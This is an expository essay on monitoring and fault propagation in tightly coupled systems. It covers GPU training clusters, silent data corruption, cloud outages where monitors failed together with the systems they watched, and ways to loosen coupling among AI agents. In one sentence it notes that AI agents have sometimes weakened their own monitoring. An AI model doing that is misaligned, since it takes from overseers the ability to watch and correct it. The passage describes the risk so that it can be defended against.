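There is a reasonable argument for public funding. A record of what passes between firms helps regulators and the whole market, but each firm pays for its share whether or not it benefits, and a firm that left its part out would save money while spoiling the record for everyone else. Companies whose agents deal with one another would face the same problem. If an order passes through agents at five companies and only four keep records, investigators may lose the step that explains the fault, and the fifth company has little reason to pay for keeping its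 own.

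## Training one model on thousands of chips

One company usually runs an entire training cluster, so there is no dispute over who pays for the monitoring records. The cluster is also about as tightly coupled as a computer system can be, because its chips have to stay in sync. If tighter coupling requires more monitoring, the effect should be visible in training clusters.

### How the chips stay in step

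A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them a little at each step. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a copy of all the weights and its own share of the training text. A step then has three parts:

1. Each chip calculates from its own text how to change every weight. This list of changes is its gradient.
2. The chips exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
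3. Each chip applies the average to its own copy, so the copies stay identical.

If three chips calculate changes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one weight, all three apply the average, 0.4. They can't calculate the average until the last change arrives, so if the chips take 4, 4 and 9 seconds, none of them can update the weight until at least 9 seconds have passed.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also divide each copy among many chips, for example by giving successive layers to different machines. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a delay spreads in such jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance. One slow chip delays its layers, those layers delay the rest of the copy, and that copy delays all the others.

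Even rare delays matter at this scale. Suppose each of 16,384 chips is independently slow in 1 step in 100,000. The chance that all are on time in a given step is 0.99999^16,384, or 85 percent, so about 15 percent of steps are slow. With 100,000 chips, 63 percent of steps would be slow.

Python, the language that controls the training, causes delays of this kind because it occasionally pauses for hundreds of milliseconds to clear unused memory, at different times on different machines. ByteDance's engineers turned off the automatic pauses and made every machine clear its memory at the same time every 500 steps. This coupled the machines slightly more tightly, and a job with 128 copies of the model ran 12.6 percent faster without any extra monitoring.

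The arithmetic also predicts that larger jobs lose more time, but Lin and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest the reason is that engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more carefully.

### Crashes

When a chip stops working, the others wait for a gradient that never arrives, and the whole job stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

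The job stopped unexpectedly every three hours on average, even though that was only one stop for every 5.8 years of an individual chip's running time. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The job spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives similar counts for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, which spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. The table compares these counts with the Llama 3 counts in Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

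| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 | 50 |
| The chip's main memory | 72 | 155 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 (includes other numerical errors) |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

Faulty chips became less of a problem because Meta fixed specific defects and quickly removed malfunctioning chips. Crashes will still become more frequent as clusters grow, and Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

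ByteDance's failure-handling system, ByteRobust, detects many crashes with simple, frequent checks that put no load on the chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its detection times with those of a job that waits for a response until it times out.

| Fault | Detection with checks | Detection without |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system failure | 2 seconds | About 10 minutes |
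| Chip lost or its driver stuck | 10 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Network card failure | 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Network switch failure | 60 seconds, after two failed checks | About 10 minutes |

When a crash produces a clear error message, finding the faulty machine typically takes another 2 to 15 minutes. With ByteRobust, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time training. Monitoring is only part of the reason, because ByteRobust also keeps spare machines ready and can save the job's progress after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent.

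### Slow machines

A slow machine slows every other machine in the job, which makes it hard to find. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a ByteDance job on 128 machines in which an internal link on one machine slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits a second. Network traffic on all the machines then fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits a second. The job ran slowly for 40 minutes while engineers from several teams looked for the cause.

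Ordinary timings can make the wrong chip look slow. Suppose chips A and B are ready to exchange gradients at second 0, chip C is ready at second 9, and the exchange takes one second. A and B each record 10 seconds of communication, 9 of which they spent waiting for C, while C records only 1.

Meta's diagnostic tool therefore looks for chips with unusually *short* communication times. If a job hangs, the tool maps which chips are waiting for which, and follows the map to the chips holding up the others. It collects records from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses them in under 5 seconds, even for 32,000 chips. The records usually take up less than a megabyte per chip, and collecting them doesn't slow the training.

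Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang. It identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases and included it in a short list of suspects in the rest. The test jobs used only hundreds of chips, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for slow machines.

#### Comparing machines with one another

Minder relies on the machines in a synchronous job doing almost identical work, so their readings should be almost identical too. The coupling helps with detection, as it does in control theory, but Minder still needs readings from every machine.

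1. It collects readings such as processor use and network congestion signals, which every machine records once a second.
2. A small neural network for each kind of reading removes noise.
3. Minder measures how far each machine's readings are from those of the others and picks the machine that differs most.
4. If the same machine stands out for four minutes, Minder raises an alert.

In tests on faults from ByteDance's clusters, Minder named the right machine 88 percent of the time, and about 10 percent of its alerts were false. It runs on a separate machine and does not disturb training.

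Deng and colleagues give Minder's reaction time as 3.6 seconds, but this covers only fetching and processing the data. If Minder runs every eight minutes, as in their example, and needs four minutes of abnormal readings, detection should take between 4 and 12 minutes. This is still much faster than manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

Minder takes readings too infrequently to locate the source of some faults. When a network switch restarts, it can disconnect 32 machines at once, and the effects reach the rest of the cluster within milliseconds. By the next reading, all the machines look abnormal. In a test on four machines, readings every millisecond did identify two faulty links, but Deng and colleagues note that such monitoring is too expensive for wide use. This supports one version of the principle, that faster-spreading faults require more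 frequent readings to locate their source.

#### Removing healthy machines on purpose

ByteRobust avoids some of this difficulty by removing a whole group of machines instead of finding the exact one at fault. When a job hangs, ByteRobust records which function each process is running. Most healthy processes should be at the same point, so it looks for the ones that differ and removes the group they belong to. In a job with 9,600 chips, a group has about eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. For a slow job, ByteRobust repeats the comparison every 10 seconds for five rounds and removes the group with the most outliers.

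This wastes computing, but much less than waiting does. If each machine has eight chips, removing seven healthy machines takes 56 chips out of use. Keeping all 9,600 chips idle for one hour wastes as much computing as leaving those 56 unused for a week. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted the job. Engineers then needed several days of testing to find that two of the six machines had defective chips.

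#### How often machines are to blame

Most slow jobs do not have a faulty machine. Lin and colleagues analysed 3,079 ByteDance jobs from the first five months of 2024, each running on at least 128 chips. In 10 percent of steps, ByteDance's software recorded when each operation started and ended. The researchers used these records to simulate how fast each job would have run if comparable operations had all taken the same time.

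By this measure, 42.5 percent of jobs were at least 10 percent slower than they could have been, and the delays wasted 10.4 percent of all chip time. Faulty machines explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7 percent of the slow jobs. More often, engineers had given the last group of layers too much work, or some chips had received longer texts than others. Machine health checks would not have revealed either problem.

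Faulty machines were rare, but jobs slowed mainly by them took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slow job. Lin and colleagues had to leave out many jobs with unusable records, so their analysis covers 56 percent of the chip time.

Sampling works well for this purpose because most delays persist from step to step. A company that records no step times will find it harder to identify slow machines. On a cluster of 504 chips described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators could identify them only by noticing that whole training sessions ran at different speeds. Timings make even a very large slowdown easier to trace. In one case from *ARGUS* (2026), step time on a job with about 4,000 chips rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. Comparing how long the same operation took across the cluster pointed to chips at two positions, and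 the job returned to normal speed after engineers removed the affected machines.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error. Suppose the second chip in the earlier example calculates a change of 400 instead of 0.4. The average becomes 133.6, and all three chips apply it. Their copies of the model are still identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

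If a chip makes a mistake while applying the average, only its own copy of the model is wrong. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check for this, which calculates a short code from each copy's weights and compares the codes. The check has also exposed software bugs that would otherwise have made the copies drift apart slowly. But it cannot detect an error that entered the average, because every copy then contains the same error.

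Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta had six cases while training Llama 3, an average of one every nine days. Those figures include only the cases that somebody noticed or could infer. When Meta began training on AMD chips, silent corruption was one of three new kinds of failure its engineers had to fix, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

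#### How much damage it does

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's checks. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made any two healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers. The weights on the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, but the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines. An engineer watching the loss, as most do, would not have noticed the fault.

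The drift was often harmless. When the researchers trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But one machine caused a sudden jump in the loss near the end of training, and its model scored zero on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training, and their models recovered.

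Each test ran entirely on one faulty machine. In a job with 1,000 copies of the model, averaging the gradients would make an error in one copy's gradient a thousand times smaller. Most of the errors would then be negligible, but some individual results were wrong by factors of more than a billion.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the most visible errors were not the most harmful. They changed random bits at different points in two small models during training. Errors in most parts of the calculation made the loss jump, but later steps largely corrected them. Errors in the part that determines which words the model attends to barely affected the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end of training.

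Methods that look for abnormal updates may miss errors that cause lasting damage without an obvious change in the update. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes one such method, which detects potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step. It worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but would presumably do less well against these errors.

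#### Checking the calculations

A checksum takes less computation than repeating a calculation, and tests whether the totals of the results agree with the totals of the inputs. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect the errors reliably. One reason, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), is that training stores numbers with so few digits that normal rounding can hide a small error. Engineers also can't easily add checksums to the chip makers' closed software.

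Repeating the calculation is more dependable but takes much more computation. Xia and colleagues limit the extra computation by repeating only the part where errors are hardest to detect and using lighter protection elsewhere. This slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on models with about a billion weights or fewer. The method assumes that errors are momentary, so a chip with a permanent defect might make the same mistake twice and pass the check.

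Ma and colleagues suggest adding one extra copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different copy at each step so that software can compare the two gradients. With 100 copies, this needs 1 percent more chips, but it checks each copy in only 1 step out of 100. If a defective chip makes an error in 1 step out of 1,000, the extra copy will catch it after 100,000 steps on average, or 23 days at 20 seconds a step. Duplicating every copy would reduce the delay to about 5.6 hours but double the number of chips.

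#### Finding the defective chip

Engineers may notice the corruption long before they find its source. Meta traced the 37 numerical failures in its later job to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous. Engineers worked out which server held those weights and then tested it.

When its other tests fail to find the faulty machine, ByteRobust reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first tests them in groups of four consecutive machines. If the error appears in the group 12 to 15, it regroups the machines so that 1, 7, 13 and 19 are together. If the error appears in that group too, machine 13 must be responsible, because it is the only one in both groups.

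This works only if the error happens again in both runs, and an intermittent fault may not repeat. The chip maker's diagnostic program isn't a good substitute, since it finds only 70 percent of such faults. In ByteDance's records, recovery took 71 minutes on average when the results stopped being valid numbers, compared with 93 seconds for a common kind of chip error.

### The cost of monitoring each fault

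All these faults occur in the same clusters, with the same coupling, but the monitoring they need is very different.

| Fault | How people notice it | Time to find the machine | Cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The job stops | Usually 2–15 minutes | Simple checks every few seconds |
| Slow machine | The job slows down | 4–12 minutes with Minder | Readings from each machine every second |
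| Silent corruption | Often they don't | Hours to days | 1.65–6.76% of training speed for selective protection, or twice the chips for full duplication |

An equation such as *M* = *kC*, which makes monitoring proportional to coupling, cannot give the right amount of monitoring for crashes, slow machines and silent corruption alike. In synchronous training, a crash is obvious without any sensors. The effects of a slow machine are also obvious, but engineers need accurate timings to find it. Silent corruption spreads to every copy of the model and leaves the copies identical, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The only dependable check is to repeat some of the work.

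Whether this protection is worth the slowdown depends on how much damage the errors do. Llama 3's training had six known cases in 54 days. Slowing the whole job by 1.65 percent would have added about 21 hours, and 6.76 percent about 88 hours. To break even by preventing all six cases, the protection would have had to save an average of about 4 hours of the cluster's time per case at the lower slowdown, or 15 hours at the higher one. Undetected errors would strengthen the case for protection, but nobody knows how many there were.

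## When the monitoring fails together with the system

Monitoring software often depends on the same machines, network and login service as the system it monitors, so a single fault can disable both. Monitoring can also cause the fault, as it did at OpenAI on 11 December 2024, when ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the company's API were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI published its own account of the outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

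### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI manages hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. Each cluster has a data plane, which does work such as running models, and a control plane, which starts, stops and changes the programs in the data plane. Engineers and programs send instructions to the control plane through its API servers.

OpenAI wanted more detailed measurements of its control planes to make its services more reliable, so it installed a new telemetry service across all its clusters. The service's configuration made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more resources to process in larger clusters.

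*Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024), an analysis from the cloud company Render, explains why telemetry often has this effect. A telemetry program usually runs on every machine and may start by requesting a list of the programs on its own machine. Kubernetes does not index its records by machine, so it may have to read the list for the whole cluster and discard most of it. In a cluster of *n* machines, the work for each request is roughly proportional to *n*, so the work for one request from every machine is roughly proportional to *n*². A cluster with 2,000 machines would therefore face 10,000 times the load of a test cluster with 20.

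OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before and found nothing wrong, because the problem affected only clusters above a certain size. Its engineers had also checked the service's processor and memory use, but not how much work it would create for the API servers.

Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a service that turns names into network addresses, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, so programs could still reach one another after the control planes failed. The copies expired over the next 20 minutes. Until then, the services looked healthy, and the rollout continued because engineers were monitoring service health. Once they expired, all the machines needed fresh addresses, which put even more load on the control planes.

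| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers approve the change |
| 2:51–3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers start to notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
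| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers knew the cause three minutes after the alert, but full recovery took another 262 minutes. To remove the telemetry service, they had to send an instruction to the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept it. They tried three workarounds at once: shrinking the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, blocking network access to the administrative APIs, and adding capacity to the API servers. Together, these eventually let them remove the service. Some clusters stayed slow afterwards because many programs were downloading what they needed at the same time.

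An earlier alert would have helped only if it had come before the control planes failed. Measuring the load on the API servers might have provided one, since the rollout began 22 minutes before the alerts.

Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's explanation. A DNS server that is already running can answer from its own memory and needs the API servers only when it starts. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the control-plane machines, a common default, and that the overload or the attempts to fix it restarted them. Mauskop is guessing from outside OpenAI, but Render had made the same mistake in January 2022 and had since moved its DNS servers. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes in May 2024, programs that were already running kept working, so an overload of this kind does not have to stop the whole service.

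OpenAI announced five remedies:

1. Roll out infrastructure changes in phases, and monitor the clusters' health as well as the services'.
2. Inject faults to check that services can run for longer without the control plane, and that OpenAI's systems detect and reverse bad changes.
3. Create emergency access to the API servers that works even when they are overloaded.
4. Separate the data plane from the control plane, so that important services don't depend on it.
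5. Speed up recovery with better caching, limits on requests during startup, and regular exercises in replacing a whole cluster.

The outage fits Perrow's objection that a safety device is another component with its own interactions, but most of the remedies deal with what still works after a failure. Only the phased rollouts require more monitoring of live systems.

### Seeing a fault and being able to remove it

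Control theory treats seeing a system's state and changing it as separate properties. Kálmán paired observability with controllability, which means that someone can bring the system to any chosen state through its inputs. Suppose that in the earlier two-component system an engineer can measure and push only the first component. If *u* is the size of the push, the equations become

*x*₁′ = *a x*₁ + *c x*₂ + *u*

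*x*₂′ = *b x*₂

The engineer knows *u*, so they can still calculate the state of the second component as *x*₂ = (*x*₁′ − *a x*₁ − *u*) / *c*. But neither *u* nor *x*₁ appears in the second equation, so nothing the engineer does can change *x*₂. If *b* is positive, the engineer can see the fault growing but can't stop it. They would need a way to influence the second component, since more sensors would not help.

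OpenAI's engineers were in a similar position, because they could see the cause but had lost the means to remove it. Google had the same kind of problem in July 2026, when a data centre in the Netherlands lost part of its power and its cooling. Google Cloud reports that engineers on one service received a power alert 39 minutes before the first customers lost their connections. The temperature in the hall reached 44°C, and engineers shut the machines down to protect them. Cooling had recovered by 9:05 pm Pacific time, but the console servers, which let engineers work on other equipment remotely, were also down. A technician had to go to the site, and the servers were not working again until 11:10 pm.

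### Common-cause failure

Even an unlikely common-cause failure can account for most of the occasions on which a system and its monitor are down together.

Suppose that a system and its monitor each fail 1 percent of the time, independently. Both are down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as a power cut, that takes down both with probability 0.1 percent. The chance that both are down becomes

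0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 11 in 10,000. The monitor still works almost 99 percent of the time overall, but it is now down in about one system failure in ten, compared with one in a hundred before.

| Arrangement | Times in 10,000 that the system and all its monitors are down |
|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1 |
| Shared fault of 0.1% | 11 |
| The same, with a monitor that fails a tenth as often by itself | 10.1 |
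| The same, with a second monitor exposed to the shared fault | 10 |
| Shared fault reduced to 0.05%, with one ordinary monitor | 6 |

Improving the monitor or adding a second one barely reduces joint failures while the shared fault remains, whereas halving the probability of that fault nearly halves them. However, engineers can measure how often each component fails, but they seldom know the probability of a shared fault until one occurs.

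Duplicate equipment often has such a fault. The Dutch data centre had two power feeds, and a three-millisecond voltage dip tripped both. In an earlier outage at OpenAI, maintenance on a database made both of its read-only copies fail at the same time.

Even physical separation may not be enough. It protects against a local power cut but not against a defect in software that every location runs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Three copies of a program, each in a different location, kept the addresses for a database service up to date. One copy was running late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. None of the three copies could restore the addresses, so people had to do it by hand.

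### Two outages that also hit dashboards and status pages

On 12 June 2025, a policy update with blank fields crashed a central part of Google Cloud around the world. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's customer notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out the fix within 40, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes started, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

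Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they had no signal that anything was wrong. But GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that the software company's monitoring caught every affected service during the outage. GitLab's staff handbook was down, but its engineers could coordinate through Slack and a separate incident-management tool.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other companies' websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the software that handles traffic crashed after a file used to identify bots doubled in size and exceeded the software's limit. Most customers could not log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

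Cloudflare's status page ran on infrastructure that didn't depend on Cloudflare, but by coincidence it went down at the same time as Cloudflare itself. Some engineers took this as a sign that someone was attacking both. This was a reasonable inference because independent systems rarely fail together by chance, but it led them away from the real cause.

The outage also hit Langfuse, a service that stores traces from AI applications. Max (2025) recounts in *Incident Report for Nov 18, 2025* that Langfuse's automatic tests detected the problem at 11:33 UTC. But all its traffic went through Cloudflare, which also managed its domain names, and Langfuse could not redirect anything without Cloudflare's dashboard. Its status page provider also depended on Cloudflare, so Langfuse could not post a notice until 12:11. Langfuse regained partial access to the dashboard at about 12:30 but decided that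 switching to an untested route during an outage was too risky.

Most traces sent to Langfuse during the three hours were lost for good. OpenAI reports that its API stayed healthy that day, so an application using that API could keep working while its traces were lost.

### What independence requires

A monitor can be independent of its system in some respects and not in others, and each kind of independence requires its own resources. Langfuse's tests, for example, detected the outage within minutes, but its means of warning customers and redirecting traffic both failed.

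#### Separate infrastructure

The external monitor that needs the fewest resources is a small program at another provider that requests a page from the service every ten seconds and raises an alarm if it gets no answer. It sends only 8,640 requests a day. It can show that the service is down, but not why, and it would miss most wrong answers from an AI agent.

Keeping a second copy of the records costs more, but for the company in the earlier example, whose agents complete a million tasks a day, storing another year of traces would cost less than $900 a month. Having a model at the second provider read them all would cost another $30,000 a day. Duplicating the alarm and the storage is much easier to justify than duplicating the analysis, although a second copy also gives thieves another place to find private data.

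Components can also store their records until the monitoring service returns. At 120 gigabytes a day, the company would need about 16 gigabytes of storage across its machines to cover an outage as long as Langfuse's.

A different provider does not guarantee independence, as Langfuse found with its status page. Engineers have to check what each supplier depends on, and keep checking, because suppliers can change their own suppliers.

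#### Separate access

Engineers need to be able to reach the monitor and the controls without going through the failed system. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company's security systems kept its own staff from the tools they needed to fix its outages. Some of those tools also depended on services that had failed.

In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. Only a handful of people had been able to use the old emergency routes. On 7 April it held a drill with more than 200 people. A two-hour drill of this size would use at least 400 hours of staff time, and the drill needs repeating as people and tools change.

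Emergency access also gives attackers another way in, and giving it to more people means more accounts to protect. AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the accounts that control a monitor should be separate from any that agents can use.

#### A limit on the load that monitoring may add

Monitoring load often peaks when the system has the least capacity to spare. Prince notes that during Cloudflare's outage, debugging and observability systems used so much processor time adding details to error reports that they slowed traffic further.

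Suppose a website handles 10,000 requests a second, 1 in 1,000 normally fails, and recording the details of each failure takes 50 milliseconds of processor time. Recording the usual ten failures a second keeps half a processor busy. If every request starts to fail, recording them all would take 500 processors. Limiting detailed records to 100 a second would reduce that to five.

The drawback is that the monitor then discards 99 percent of the details during the worst failures. This matters little if the failures are all alike, but it could hide a rare fault that started the others. Engineers also have to measure the load in the right place. A limit on the telemetry service's processor use would not have prevented OpenAI's outage, because the work fell on the API servers. After its own telemetry overload, Render began watching for requests from unexpected sources that use a lot of resources.

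A monitor that can act also needs a limit on its actions. During the AWS outage of October 2025, an automatic system checked servers and took unhealthy ones out of use. It checked some new servers before their network settings had arrived, so it repeatedly removed healthy servers and put them back. Engineers stopped this by turning off part of the automation, nearly three hours after their monitoring had detected the problem. AWS decided to limit how much capacity such checks can remove, although this will keep some faulty servers in use when many are faulty.

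#### A safe default when the monitor goes silent

Silence from a monitor could mean that the system is healthy or that the monitor has stopped. To tell the difference, the monitor can send a regular signal called a heartbeat to a separate program. If it sends one every ten seconds and the network loses 1 percent of them at random, an alarm for every missing heartbeat would produce about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missing in a row reduces this to about one every four months and delays the detection of a real failure by only 20 seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than one every four months.

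Someone also has to decide in advance what the system does while the monitor is down. It can fail closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, and stop until the monitor is back, or it can fail open and keep running unmonitored. If the monitor is down 1 percent of the time, the system will be stopped or unmonitored for about 88 hours a year.

Whether a system should keep running when its monitor fails (fail open) or shut down (fail closed) depends on how the cost of an idle hour compares with the expected loss from an unwatched one. Suppose an idle hour costs $10,000 and an unwatched hour carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If the accident would cost $1 million, the expected loss per unwatched hour is $1,000, so failing open is cheaper. If it would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so failing closed is cheaper. Failing open is riskier than these averages if an attacker can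 disable the monitor, because the attacker would choose when to do it.

After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both moved towards failing open for checks on ordinary traffic, where an interruption usually does more harm than a missed check. Where possible, Cloudflare first falls back on the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing "stale". This works for a list of settings but not for a monitor's verdict, because approving an agent's last action doesn't show that its next one is safe.

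A fallback that activates only when a monitor stops responding does not help if the monitor keeps returning wrong results. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Engineers can look for this problem by regularly giving the monitor a harmless fault it should catch. A monitor that catches 90 percent of such faults will miss one test in ten even when it is working, but it will miss three in a row only 1 time in 1,000. With hourly tests, engineers would need two to three hours to be that sure the monitor had failed. More frequent tests would shorten the wait, but each one uses some of the monitor's capacity, and staff must be able to tell test alarms from real ones.

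## Loosening the coupling instead of watching it more closely

Fast, independent monitoring is one way to stop a fault in time, but it is expensive. Engineers can also slow the fault's spread, which gives their existing monitor more time to catch it.

### Slower spread or a faster response

In the earlier model, a fault that starts in one agent grows at rate *g* until a response stops it after time *T*. To keep the chance of corrupting 100 agents to 5 percent, a company needs

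*g* × *T* ≤ 3.5.

Only the product of the growth rate and the response time matters, so halving either one has the same effect. The company should start with whichever is cheaper to halve.

Suppose the number of corrupted agents doubles every 10 minutes, so *g* is 0.0693 per minute, and the response takes 200 minutes. The product is 13.9, about four times the limit, so the company needs two halvings. These monthly prices are invented:

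| | First halving | Second halving |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | $20,000 for more staff on call | $60,000 for a full night shift |
| Growth rate | $8,000 for checking claims before agents accept them | $50,000 in tasks that fail because agents lack information |

Halving both the growth rate and the response time once costs $28,000 a month. Halving only the growth rate, twice, costs $58,000, and halving only the response time, twice, costs $80,000, so a company that bought only faster monitoring would pay nearly three times as much as it needed to.

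If halving the growth rate once would cost more than $60,000 in lost work, the company should pay only for a faster response. If halving it again would cost less than $20,000, the company should keep its current response time.

Some conditions favour loosening the coupling regardless of price. If corrupted agents can also recover, halving the rate of corruption may stop the fault from growing, while halving the response time only halves the product of growth rate and response time. The response also can't be faster than any human review it includes. If that review takes 30 minutes and the fault doubles every minute, the product is at least 20.8, so the company would have to slow the fault to a sixth of its speed or remove people from the response.

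### Ways to loosen a coupling

Engineers can limit how much one component passes on. Halving the number of messages an agent may send halves the growth rate. Engineers can also limit how far a claim travels. If each agent tells three others, and agents may pass a claim on only twice before someone checks it against its source, the claim reaches at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents.

An automatic cut-off, called a circuit breaker in software, stops one component from calling another that keeps failing. Suppose a service that receives 100 requests a second stops answering, and each caller waits 30 seconds before giving up. Soon 3,000 requests are waiting and using up the callers' memory. A breaker that trips after five failures in a row rejects later requests immediately, then occasionally lets one through to check whether the service has recovered. But an agent that returns plausible falsehoods never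 trips the breaker, because calls to it still succeed. Cut-offs that trip at different times can also spread problems, as the trading firms' withdrawals did in the Flash Crash.

Separate compartments limit how far a fault can spread, however fast it moves. This makes them useful for shared memory, where slowing the spread isn't possible. A false entry in a memory shared by 100 agents can reach all of them at once, but it can reach only ten agents if they work in ten equal groups with separate memories. The split also cuts the number of pairs that can interact from 4,950 to 450, so there is less to monitor. However, the groups repeat one another's work unless engineers connect them, and the connection needs its own checks.

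Staged releases also limit how many agents a faulty change reaches before engineers notice the fault. Engineers give a new model or prompt to 1 percent of agents, wait, then extend it to 10 percent and finally to all. Each wait has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, cached DNS records hid the damage long enough for the rollout to continue. An hour-long stage would likewise miss a false memory entry that has no effect until a week later.

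In an independent check, an agent compares a claim with a source other than the sender, such as the original web page, before relying on it. If the check catches 80 percent of false claims, the rate of corruption in the earlier example falls from 0.07 to 0.014 per minute, and the average fault takes about five and a half hours instead of 66 minutes to reach 100 agents. The benefit is smaller if the checker runs on the same model as the sender, since both may make the same mistake.

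A buffer is a stock of work or information that lets one component continue while another is down. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which agents post findings to a shared store and never wait for a particular agent. An agent that fails at every step posts nothing, so the group loses only that agent's contribution. A buffer like this protects the group when an agent stops, but it would still deliver a false finding to every agent that reads the store.

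#### How a buffer can hide a fault

Suppose one agent prepares 100 records an hour, another uses 100 an hour, and 400 are waiting between them. If the first agent stops, the second works normally for four hours, and anyone watching only the final output sees nothing wrong. An alert set to go off when 360 records are left would do so after 24 minutes, leaving more than three and a half hours for repairs.

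That alert fails if the first agent keeps working but starts producing false records, because the stock stays at 400. The first false record gets used four hours later, and by then 400 more are behind it. Someone has to check the records as they enter the buffer.

### Experiments on how agents are arranged

Engineers can also change which agents exchange messages. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems on writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Scores ran from 0 to 100.

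| Arrangement | How agents communicate | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent above others who also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | All talk to each other | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each passes work to the next | 23.7 |

The ranking was the same for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of adding errors. But the study tested only two systems per arrangement, and the systems also differed in their roles and prompts. Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's result to a senior agent that sees several agents' answers to the same question, so the benefit may come as much from duplicated work as from hierarchy. The type of task mattered about as much as the arrangement, with an average fall of 22.6 points for code and 4.7 for translation.

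Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied errors that arose naturally. They compared five arrangements, all with the same tools and computing budget, across 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark. The six benchmarks covered web research, finance, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification |
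|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
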